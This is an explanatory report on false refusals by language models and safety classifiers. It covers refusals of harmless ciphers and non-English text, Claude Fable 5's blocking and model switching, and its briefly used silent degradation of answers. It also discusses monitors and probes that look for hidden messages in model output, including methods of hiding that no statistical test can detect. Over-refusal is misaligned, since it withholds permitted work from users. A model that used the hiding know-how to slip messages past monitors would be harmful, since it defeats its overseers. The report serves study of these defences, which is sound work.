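Qwen and Tülu refused no more harmless requests in bold letters than in plain ones. The gap between Tülu's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests still fell by about half, because it refused 44% of harmful requests in bold letters, compared with 95% in plain English. Look-alike letters mainly made Tülu refuse more harmless requests, while bold letters mainly made it refuse fewer harmful ones. Bold letters had some of both effects on Llama.

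Three of the four models read the bold letters perfectly, but Mistral couldn't read them at all, so its refusals are no evidence of how it judges harm.

These results show that the effect depends on both the model and the encoding, but not why. Part of the reason may be that some encodings are easier to read. Familiarity may matter too, since decorative bold text is common online, whereas people mostly write English in Cyrillic look-alikes to deceive a reader or a filter.

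Five other encodings gave no usable comparison across the models. None of the four models could read Base64 or invisible tag characters, and most of the other encodings led to too much repetition in three of them. The experiment therefore can't show how a model that reads Base64 would treat a harmless Base64 message.

### What further training repaired

Tülu 3 has published versions from three stages of its training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program can check. To reduce over-refusal, the training data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

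| Result | After imitation | After preference training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain, harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain, harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alike letters, harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alike letters, harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alike letters, harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

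The later stages helped with encoded requests about as much as with plain ones. Both gaps rose by roughly a quarter of a point, so the encoded gap remained 0.34 below the plain one, almost the same difference as at the start. The finished model still refused three times as many harmless requests in look-alike letters as in plain English.

The refusal rate for harmful requests written in look-alike letters went from 0.99 to 0.94, a change within the range of chance, so a test with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

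Zhang and colleagues had made a similar mistake. Before they had results for plain requests, they saw refusals of encoded requests fall and concluded that training was fixing the problem with encoding. The plain results showed that the model was mostly refusing less overall, so they withdrew the claim.

### Should a model refuse such text anyway?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a test can't show whether either of two models recognises harm if it gives them nearly the same score when one has a gap of 0.61 and the other a gap of zero. They take no position on whether models are right to refuse look-alike letters on the grounds that few legitimate users send them.

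The reply is fairly convincing for look-alike letters, since a novelist or puzzle maker has little reason to write whole English sentences with them. It is weaker for decorative bold text, and it hardly justifies Llama's refusal of readable English. It also doesn't apply to a simple letter-shift cipher, which appears in children's books.

The results may not generalize. All four models are small, only two encodings gave usable comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues used the same 200 requests to choose their settings and report their results. Even the harmless requests are on sensitive themes, which probably makes refusal more likely than for a message like "meet at noon". None of the requests was a poem or a puzzle. The experiment also encoded each request completely, whereas people who want help with a cipher usually explain the task in ordinary language.

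### Harmless ciphers on larger models

Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that disguise or transform a request. Only one, from 2025, reported how often a model wrongly flagged harmless requests in the same form. In it, Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them harmless but kept the alarming words, then encoded them with five ciphers. In the worst case, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 40% of them. Without a rate for the same requests in plain English, it is unclear how much of this was due to the cipher and how much to the alarming words.

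An experiment on decoding gives more encouraging evidence. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, gave several models 78 harmless texts in different ciphers and asked them to recover the originals. The texts included literature, quotations, legal writing and imitations of Shakespeare. The table shows how often three of the models recovered a text exactly:

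| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (each letter moves a fixed number of places) | 99% | 90% | 58% |
| Atbash (A becomes Z, B becomes Y, and so on) | 90% | 17% | 28% |
| Morse code | 95% | 86% | 56% |
| Bacon's cipher | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A model that recovers a text exactly hasn't refused to decode it, so Claude refused at most about 1% of the Caesar texts, 10% of the Atbash texts and 5% of the Morse texts. Most of its Atbash failures were probably small errors, because its output was very close to the original on average.

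The low scores don't imply refusals either. GPT-4o's Atbash output often contained part of the right answer, which suggests the model lacked the skill. Bacon's cipher needs nearly eight times as many tokens as the original text, and none of the models could handle it.

A filter in front of the model did much more damage. Maskey and colleagues added a perplexity filter to GPT-4o, essentially the test on ciphers that Alon and Kamfonas had proposed. Exact decoding of harmless Caesar texts fell from 90% to 10%, although the model could read them. Morse code passed through the filter without loss, possibly because dots and dashes are easier to predict than scrambled letters.

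These models date from 2024, and the researchers gave them a worked example of each cipher. Decoding a message is also a different task from obeying one, so the results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. No one seems to have published a count of how often the leading models of 2026 refuse harmless ciphers or word puzzles.

### Refusals in other languages

The language of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it, since developers do much of their safety training in English. The effect varies widely between models, and some refuse requests more often in English than in other languages.

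*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of the refused prompts were about race or ethnicity. The paper suggests that particular English wordings triggered the refusals. Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

*IndicSafe* (2026) found very high refusal rates for harmless prompts in some South Asian languages. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of those in Punjabi, while Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22% to 33% in most of the languages tested. GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates. A small model may decline a Punjabi request because it can't read it, as Mistral did with bold letters, so these figures may partly measure how well the models read these languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the average refusal rate for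 harmless prompts in languages with little training data was only 9.8%.

Pan and colleagues built a multilingual test, MORBench, with 8,400 prompts in seven languages. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the prompts differ between languages and Pan and colleagues selected those most likely to cause false refusals. The same model refused 6% of English prompts that weren't selected this way.

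The causes of refusal may differ between languages too. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text in neutral language. For one Qwen model, more than 30% of the falsely refused Spanish texts contained swear words. Across the models tested, under 8% of the falsely refused French texts did, so something else must have caused most of the French refusals.

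Some differences may come from how researchers count refusals. OR-Bench's original phrase search works only in English, so it would miss a refusal in German. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* built its French and German phrase lists from refusals that models had written in those languages, instead of translating the English list.

Training can reduce the problem. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares three models on harmless prompts that differ only slightly from harmful ones. Two of the models also had a version with multilingual safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused in six of the languages:

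| Language | Olmo | Apertus | Llama | Apertus, after training | Llama, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 6.5 | 14.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 44.8 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Basque | 13.5 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 10.2 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Czech | 47.9 | 7.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dutch | 38.9 | 14.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

No language was consistently difficult. Amharic had the highest false refusal rate of the six languages for Llama before the extra training and the lowest for Olmo. The training nearly eliminated false refusals, and it worked even for Basque, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Training on harmless examples in several ciphers might similarly reduce false refusals in ciphers that a model can read but hasn't seen in safety training.

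## Can detectors of hidden messages in model output tell an acrostic from a leak?

An attacker might get a model to hide a password in what looks like ordinary advice, so that an accomplice can recover it. Some detectors look for such leaks by running statistical tests on the finished text. Others, called probes, read the model's activations while it writes. On the evidence so far, neither kind can reliably tell a leak from a harmless acrostic.

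### Statistical tests on the finished text

Linguistic steganalysis is the search for hidden messages in text. Researchers often explain it with a story about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who plan an escape through letters that a warden, Eve, reads first. Eve blocks any letter that seems to hide something, even if the hidden message is harmless.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 detection methods, all of them neural networks. Researchers have mostly tested these on film reviews, tweets and news articles, and good results there may not carry over to poems. In the related task of spotting AI-written text, *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested classifiers on kinds of text and language models that were both absent from their training data. The average macro F1 score (100%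 is perfect) ranged from 43.3% to 81.1% depending on the kind of text.

The monitor that Dimgba and Williams tested adds up 17 weighted measurements:

| What it measures | Number | How |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 10 | Two small language models each supply five figures: the average log probability of the tokens, the perplexity, how much the probabilities vary between tokens, the share of unusually improbable tokens, and how much the average varies between sentences |
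| Disagreement | 5 | Differences between the two models' scores |
| Meaning | 2 | Whether the response seems to answer the request, and how close it is in meaning to a paraphrase of itself |

The ten measurements of predictability alone gave an AUC of 0.891, nearly as high as the 0.897 from all 17 measurements together. The monitor is therefore mostly a more elaborate version of the perplexity filters described earlier. None of its measurements depends on the content of a hidden message.

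To test it, Dimgba and Williams had two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, write 160 plain answers on ten topics, such as time management. They then made versions with hidden messages. The main results come from the 104 answers that could carry a message by every method they tried. One method controlled the choice of every token, which could leave odd spellings and broken sentences. A subtler one swapped a few words for synonyms and carried at most four bits.

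The system rewrote every response that the monitor flagged. The table shows the results at two thresholds:

| Result | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 72 of 104 (69%) | 1 of 104 |
| Clean responses rewritten | 35 of 104 (34%) | 1 of 104 |

At the strict threshold, the monitor flagged synonym messages no more often than clean text. It raised one false alarm in 104 clean responses, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

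No threshold would have worked well for messages hidden by swapping synonyms, because their scores overlap too much with those of clean text. A response with swapped synonyms scored higher than a clean one only about 73% of the time. If one response in 1,000 carried such a message, the system at the sensitive threshold would rewrite about 490 clean responses for every message it stopped.

In a follow-up experiment, Dimgba and Williams combined ten versions of the monitor, each trained without one of the ten topics. Nine of the ten flagged a clean answer about time management for graduate students, even though nine of the ten had trained on it as an example of clean text. All ten flagged the version with a hidden message, which differed from the clean answer by one word.

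All the clean responses were plain prose, so these rates don't apply to verse or puzzles. As with perplexity filters, a lipogram would probably trigger more alarms than plain prose. For an acrostic, the pattern of initial letters might matter less than the fact that the text is a poem. Both predictions are inferences from the list of measurements.

A change of style can also look like a hidden message. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) point out in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that ordinary fine-tuning shifts the output statistics that steganalysis relies on. By that reasoning, a model fine-tuned to write sonnets could trigger a test that compares its output with the original model's.

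Dimgba and Williams used clean text only from the two models that wrote the hidden messages. Detectors for watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text's origin, have been tested for false alarms on a wider range of text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) chose thresholds to cover several sources of innocent text, including human writing, output from another family of models and output from a harmlessly fine-tuned model. On new texts from these sources, the average false-positive rates were between 0.4% and 1.3%. Rates were lowest on the clean model's own text, at 0.3% or less, so a threshold based only on that text could have caused more false alarms on the others.

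Recovering a message from a text doesn't prove that someone hid one there. *XMark* (2026) notes that a decoder for watermarks that carry a short message may return a message from unmarked text, and that researchers have paid little attention to this problem.

### What rewriting would do to an acrostic

Dimgba and Williams used a 2-billion-parameter model to rewrite flagged responses. They told it to keep the meaning, facts, constraints and useful detail while changing the wording and sentence structure. In the follow-up experiment, the system rewrote 16 of 48 clean responses. The rewrites had an average similarity in meaning to the originals of 0.96, where 1 means identical. But the same model supplied the similarity scores, and no person checked them.

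A rewrite can be similar in meaning to the original without preserving a pattern of letters. The four sentences of the answer about time management began with M, P, A and R. When the system rewrote the version with a hidden message, the result had six sentences, beginning with J, T, B, A, A and R. It also advised taking breaks, which the original had not mentioned.

The experiment didn't include acrostics or lipograms, so what would happen to them is an inference. The birthday poem for Anna might come back like this:

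> Blow out the candles,
> one for every year.
> We are all together
> and no one keeps count.

The meaning is much the same, but the first letters now spell "Bowa". If a rewriter had a 50% chance of keeping each line's first letter, an eight-line acrostic would survive about once in 256 attempts.

A lipogram would be even more fragile, since one wrong word breaks it. A rewriter could change "A dog ran across our lawn at dawn" to "At dawn, a dog ran across the grass", which means nearly the same thing but contains an e. If 40% of the words a rewriter normally used contained an e, only about one ten-word sentence in 165 would avoid the letter by chance.

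Telling the rewriter to keep constraints might help if it noticed the rule, but it would then have to compose a new acrostic or lipogram, which is hard for a small model. Research on watermarks gives some support for expecting the rewriter to fail. *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) uses acrostics as one part of a harmless hidden mark, and combines them with other features because a single-feature mark doesn't withstand paraphrasing well.

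As with the sanitiser's deletions, the user might not realise that a defence had changed the text.

### A probe that detects encoding

A probe can detect things that a test on the finished text would miss. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognise when a model is encoding information. They used nine encodings, including a letter-shift cipher, hexadecimal code, acrostics, chains of synonyms and messages carried by word length.

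The training examples came in pairs. In both examples of a pair, the model answered an ordinary question, and in one of them it also had to encode a given string and add the result to its answer. Each encoding had 100 to 200 examples.

The probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1, based on the model's activations when it wrote that token. An alarm depends on the highest average over any five tokens in a row:

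response score = max over t of (s_t + s_(t+1) + s_(t+2) + s_(t+3) + s_(t+4)) / 5

Here s_t is the score of token t. The probe flags a response that scores above 0.307, a threshold Revankar and colleagues set using 500 ordinary responses.

They also tested whether the probe could recognise an encoding it had not been trained on, holding out each of the nine encodings in turn and training on the other eight. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000, depending on the model. For acrostics it was 0.989 on Qwen-7B and 0.873 on Mistral-7B. Acrostics and hexadecimal code look nothing alike, so the probe must have learned something more general than the appearance of the text. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.518 on Qwen-7B's output, barely better than chance.

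This probe might avoid one kind of false alarm that affects text searches. If the first letters of a model's answer happened to spell "riot", the model would not have been encoding anything, so the probe should stay below its threshold. However, the experiment didn't test accidental acrostics.

The training data did not teach the probe to distinguish harmless encoding from harmful encoding. Every positive example involved encoding and every negative example was an ordinary answer, so a probe that detected encoding regardless of its purpose could get a perfect score on these pairs. Such a probe would respond the same way to a model hiding a password in an acrostic and a model writing an acrostic for Anna's birthday.

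Westphal and colleagues instead trained probes to recover the secret itself from the activations of models fine-tuned to leak secrets from prompts. In the later layers, the probes were up to 33% more accurate on these models than on the originals. A gap like this is evidence that someone has tampered with a model, so a single request for an acrostic shouldn't trigger an alarm. However, it doesn't help an operator when an attacker instructs an unmodified model to leak information.

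### False alarms from 0% to 100%

Revankar and colleagues tested their probe on several kinds of text. The last row of the table shows malicious encoding for comparison.

| Text | Number of items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses from four models | 1,489 | None flagged |
| Solutions to maths problems | 300 | None flagged |
| Harmless encoding tasks, Qwen-7B | 46 | 0% flagged |
| Harmless encoding tasks, Mistral-7B | 46 | 18.8% flagged |
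| Harmless encoding tasks, Phi-3.5 | 46 | 100% flagged |
| Harmless constrained writing | 5 | Average score 0.76, above the threshold |
| Harmless explanations of encoding | 5 | Average score 0.72, above the threshold |
| Malicious encoding | 5 | Average score 0.81, above the threshold |

The 1,489 ordinary responses contained no encoding, so the absence of alarms on them doesn't show whether the detector would flag an acrostic. Some of the prompts were harmful requests, which counted as negative examples because the responses contained no encoding.

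These responses may also have been unusually easy for the detector. Revankar and colleagues set the threshold at the 98.5th percentile of their 500 ordinary responses, so the detector should flag about 1.5% of similar text. That would be about 22 of the 1,489 responses, but it flagged none. One possible reason is that models often refuse harmful requests in a sentence or two, which leaves fewer chances for a high score.

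The 46 encoding tasks included requests for explanations of Base64, a letter-shift cipher and acrostic poetry, and for programs that use encoding software. A model can do many of these tasks without encoding much itself. But to write an acrostic, it has to choose words that fit a message, which is what the probe learned to recognise. This difference could explain why, on Qwen-7B, constrained writing triggered the probe and the 46 tasks didn't.

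It doesn't account for the scores on explanations of encoding. Five of these explanations averaged 0.72, and since no score can exceed 1, at least three must have been above the threshold of 0.307. But the highest score among the 46 tasks on Qwen-7B, which also included explanations, was 0.264. The small sets probably used the same model, since 0.307 is the threshold for Qwen-7B.

Both results can be correct if the prompts differed. Explaining Base64 requires some encoding only if the explanation includes a worked example. A difference in how the researchers processed the activations could also matter. When they left out either of two steps that put the activations on a standard scale, the false-positive rate on ordinary text rose from 0% to between 83% and 97%. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

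Five texts can show that false alarms on constrained writing happen, but not how often. An average of 0.76 means at least four of the five were above the threshold. Four alarms out of five would be compatible with any true rate from about 28% to over 99%, and that range assumes the five were a random sample of such requests, which is unlikely. By comparison, *TextSeal* (2026) checked a watermark detector's false alarms on a million Wikipedia passages.

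The larger set also gives an imprecise estimate, since no alarms in 46 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. For Mistral-7B, the 18.8% is 26 alarms in 138 runs, because Revankar and colleagues repeated the 46 tasks with each of three separately trained probes. The repetitions help measure variation between probes, but they don't add new kinds of harmless request.

### Is the model or the probe at fault?

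Revankar and colleagues attribute the range from 0% to 100% to the host model, the language model whose activations the probe reads. They think Qwen-7B represents explaining Base64 differently from encoding a stolen password, while Phi-3.5 represents both in much the same way. If so, no linear probe (one that only adds up weighted activations) could separate the two tasks in Phi-3.5.

Some evidence supports this view. All three models had the same 46 tasks and the same kind of training data, yet their results were very different. Luck in training is an unlikely cause, since the rate for Mistral-7B stayed between 17% and 22% across the three probes.

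But the training data could also be responsible. The probe saw no examples of harmless encoding, so training did not teach it to separate harmless from harmful encoding. On Qwen-7B, its decision boundary may have ended up in a useful place by luck. On Phi-3.5, a linear probe with better training data might have succeeded where this one failed.

Revankar and colleagues support their view with a plot of activations in which ordinary answers, explanations of encoding and malicious encoding overlap for Phi-3.5 but not for Qwen-7B. The activations have thousands of dimensions, but the plot shows only the few directions in which they vary most. Groups that overlap in those directions can be clearly separate in others.

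Their recommendations are also consistent with the other explanation. They suggest a non-linear classifier as a possible remedy for Phi-3.5, which could work only if the activations contain the distinction. For Mistral-7B, recalibrating with harmless encoding examples greatly reduced false alarms without changing the model.

The host model therefore affects how often this probe raises false alarms, but the experiment doesn't show that no probe could make the distinction on Phi-3.5. A direct test would train a new probe on that model, with harmless encoding tasks among the negative examples, and try it on unfamiliar tasks. If the new probe still flagged everything, the model would be the more likely cause.

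### Reading the model before it answers

Revankar and colleagues also tried to measure intent more directly by applying the probe to the last token of a request, before the model writes anything. The score was higher when the model was about to do the encoding itself than when it was about to pass the encoding to a tool, such as a Python interpreter.

The test covered 126 tasks for an AI agent, of which 81 were attacks and 45 were harmless. The attacks averaged a score of 0.11 and the harmless tasks 0.62. With a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless tasks, the early reading caught 60 of the 81 attacks, while the original reading, taken while the model wrote, caught 31. This comparison understates how well the original reading works, because the model refused 27 of the attacks, leaving nothing to detect.

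The early reading helps catch attacks that rely on tools, but it measures how the model plans to do the work, so someone who asks an agent to encode a harmless file with a tool might look like an attacker. The results don't give a separate false-positive rate for such requests, and only 15 of the 45 harmless tasks were related to encoding.

The two readings together still missed some attacks in which the model hid information through its choice of words. Revankar and colleagues report that these attacks' scores overlapped with those of harmless constrained writing. An acrostic that leaks a password could be hard to tell from a birthday acrostic for the same reason.

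### Hiding that leaves no statistical trace

Some methods of hiding leave nothing for a statistical test to find. Yan and colleagues credit the cryptographer Christian Cachin with the standard way to measure this, which he proposed in 1998. It compares the probability P(x) of each text x in ordinary writing with its probability Q(x) when there is a hidden message:

D = sum over all texts x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

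This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. When it is zero, a test that flags 1% of ordinary texts also flags 1% of texts with hidden messages, and lowering the threshold raises both rates equally. By the formula for precision given earlier, the share of alarms that are correct then equals the share of all texts that hide something, so an alarm provides no information.

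If D is small but not zero, a general result called Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can do:

TPR − FPR ≤ √(D / 2)

For example, if D is 0.0002 (using natural logarithms), even the best detector's true-positive rate can be at most one percentage point higher than its false-positive rate.

Yan and colleagues compare six hiding methods that have mathematical proofs of security, and four of them achieve a D of zero at every step. The proofs assume that the sender uses the same probabilities that the observer considers normal, and that the observer has no other evidence, such as knowledge of a secret agreement. The methods also have practical problems. For example, the receiver's software may split the text into different tokens from the sender's and fail to recover the message.

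A probe might not help. In many of these methods, a separate program hides the message by choosing among the tokens the model proposes. The model's activations depend only on the request and the text so far, so if the text has the same probabilities as usual, the activations do too.

An acrostic, by contrast, has a pattern that a simple search can find. Making a detector more sensitive could therefore increase false alarms on acrostics without catching any perfectly hidden messages. An operator could try to destroy those messages by rewriting every answer, but this would probably also ruin every acrostic that a user had asked for.

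## What do false alarms cost writers, students and teachers?

*Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page for one of its Claude models, warns that harmless Base64 strings, commit hashes and hexadecimal sequences (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) can trigger the filters. The filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A commit hash is unrelated to these weapons, but it can look like an attempt to disguise a request.

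Anthropic advises users who need encoded content to surround it with text that explains how and why they use it. But in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, it asks developers, who connect their own software to Claude, to consider whether the encoded content is essential. It also suggests that they log blocked requests and have their software resend them to an older model, Sonnet 4. Neither page gives a false alarm rate.

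A puzzle writer can usually follow the advice by adding a sentence or two. Suppose she has written the treasure-hunt clue "4c 6f 6f 6b 20 75 70", which is "Look up" in hexadecimal, and wants to ask Claude whether it is too easy. She can explain that it is a clue for a birthday party. But if she also explains how the code works, she can no longer test whether Claude would recognise it unaided.

A cryptography teacher has fewer ways to avoid false alarms, because encoded data is the subject of the lesson. The teacher can put an explanation at the top of a worksheet, but a student who pastes in only exercise 7 will leave the explanation out. If the teacher builds a homework helper on Claude, the program has to attach the explanation to every request.

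It is also unclear how well explanations work. Announcing a code without giving a reason made one of Zhang and colleagues' small open models refuse more often, but Anthropic advises giving a reason, and its classifiers may behave differently from that model. Attackers can also invent reasons, so a filter that accepted every explanation would be easy to evade.

### Why Fable 5 flags requests that are probably harmless

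The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what happens after a request is flagged. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is one example. Its classifiers look mainly for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch.

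Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had tuned them cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 quickly and safely. It argued that the model could give attackers help they couldn't get from a search engine, and that the same question may be useful coming from a biologist and dangerous coming from someone else. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might try to exploit them. For the time being, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

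Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to Fable 5. In a post about the return, it described its approach as a "safety margin". Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests, especially ones worded to fool them, so the company sets them to trigger on any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some it knows are likely to be harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

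A wide margin is likely to cause more false alarms on unusual writing. A request for a pasta recipe looks clearly safe, but a page of ciphertext doesn't, even if it decodes to the same recipe. This is an inference from how the margin works, since Anthropic has not published a separate rate for encoded text on Fable 5.

### Three figures for the share of traffic affected

Anthropic has published three small percentages that are easy to confuse:

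| Figure | What it counts | System |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Harmless queries refused | The Constitutional Classifiers described earlier |
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Fable 5 at launch |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected, by Anthropic's estimate | One Fable 5 safeguard, against work on advanced AI |

The figures for queries and sessions can't be compared directly, because a session may contain many queries. If sessions averaged 20 queries and 4% of sessions contained one flagged query each, only 0.2% of queries would be flagged. The figure for sessions also includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

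An average over all users is also a poor estimate for any one of them, because most people never ask about virology, while a biology student may do so in every session.

### Blocking and visible switching

A plain block leaves the user with no answer. It is the default for developers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5. The developer's software receives a refusal labeled with a category such as biology, and the developer can set the software to retry automatically on another model.

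When a request is flagged in the apps, Claude switches models by default, tells the user and labels the new answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal from Fable. This is surely right for a student with a simple homework question, which both models can answer. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose another model.

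The switch lowers performance more on difficult work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, but Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% when tested on its own. Fable's combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks if all of them counted equally.

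Blocking lowered scores far more in the affected subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second among the models compared. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and fell to 94th. A drop that large means the safeguards blocked roughly 40% of the questions.

A single false alarm can also affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch. The user can return to Fable, but the flagged message remains and may trigger another switch. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. A novelist who uploads a manuscript with one chapter about a laboratory could therefore be switched to Opus while asking about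 the punctuation in a different chapter. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps, but the novelist would first have to work out which passage triggered the switch.

### Silent intervention

In its first days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. It applied to work on advanced AI models, such as building systems to train them across many computers or designing chips for them. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break that rule.

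According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would keep answering such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's activations or apply a small amount of extra training. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic that Fortune (2026) reported was for this safeguard alone. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to another passage of the card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

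Critics told Fortune that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. A tool that does neither is a particularly serious risk for someone flagged by mistake. A student whose coursework on training small models resembled the forbidden work could receive poor code and conclude that the method was at fault, or that she had misunderstood the lecture. She would have no reason to rephrase the request or try another model. She also couldn't report the error, and Anthropic relies on such reports to make its safeguards more precise.

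Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once, and by 11 June it had revised the system card. Flagged requests of this kind now go visibly to an Opus model. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told *WIRED*, in a statement that the software developer Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic apologised but did not say what had been wrong with its original reasoning. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals altogether.

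### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written a word. The rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* depend on the category:

| Category | Harmless work that may trigger it | Charged if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Ordinary security work | No |
| Biology | Beneficial life science | Yes |
| Advanced AI development | Ordinary machine learning | Yes |
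| Extracting the model's reasoning | A prompt with a "scratchpad" for the model to fill in | Yes |
| Other harms | Various | No |
| No category given | Not stated | No |

Anthropic charges for blocked requests to make large-scale attacks expensive, since an attacker may send thousands of variations of the same request. It says it charges only in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. But if a block comes partway through an answer, it charges for the request and whatever the model had already written, in any category. An answer from the replacement model costs extra.

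False alarms cost most people little money. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked question of 300 tokens costs about a third of a cent. A blocked request that includes a manuscript of 100,000 tokens costs a dollar, and each new attempt costs another dollar. A low false-positive rate limits the total charged to harmless users, but each person who gets a false alarm still pays without getting an answer.

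The rules don't make clear whether Anthropic would charge for a blocked cipher. If the block got no category, it would be free. But the Sonnet 4.5 filters that react to encoded strings were designed to detect content about weapons of mass destruction, so a similar alarm on a newer model might count as biology and incur a charge.

The category for extracting the model's reasoning comes closest to flagging a request for its form. Anthropic mentions prompts that ask for the reasoning "verbatim or in full", or that reserve a section of the answer for it. A mathematics teacher might use nearly the same words to get a complete worked solution for a class. Anthropic says users can still ask Claude to explain an answer briefly. It recommends rewording the prompt because this category has no recommended replacement model.

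Anthropic keeps all business customers' traffic with Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Publishers and schools that use the model through a business account have to accept this for unpublished manuscripts and student work.

### A test with 120 academic questions

An independent test in June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured how often Fable 5 blocked ordinary academic questions. It used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question went to the model separately, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer.

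| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore an energy source after intense exercise.

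All 120 questions were in the same format and in plain English, without ciphers, verse or encoded strings. Only the subject changed, so it must explain the difference in results. The test is good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers reacted to biology as a subject, even at school level. It doesn't show whether they would react to an acrostic about mathematics.

The testers deliberately chose several subjects close to the classifiers' targets, so the overall figure of 36% is not an estimate for normal use. The groups of questions are also small. None of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The difference between 15 blocks in high-school biology and 11 in virology could be chance, so it is weak evidence that the classifier was stricter with beginners than with virologists.

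These blocks also roughly matched Anthropic's announcement that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus. In the apps, a student would have received an answer from Opus 4.8. The testers used Claude Code, a programming tool, and were told in an error message that the request violated Anthropic's usage policy. They point out that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents.

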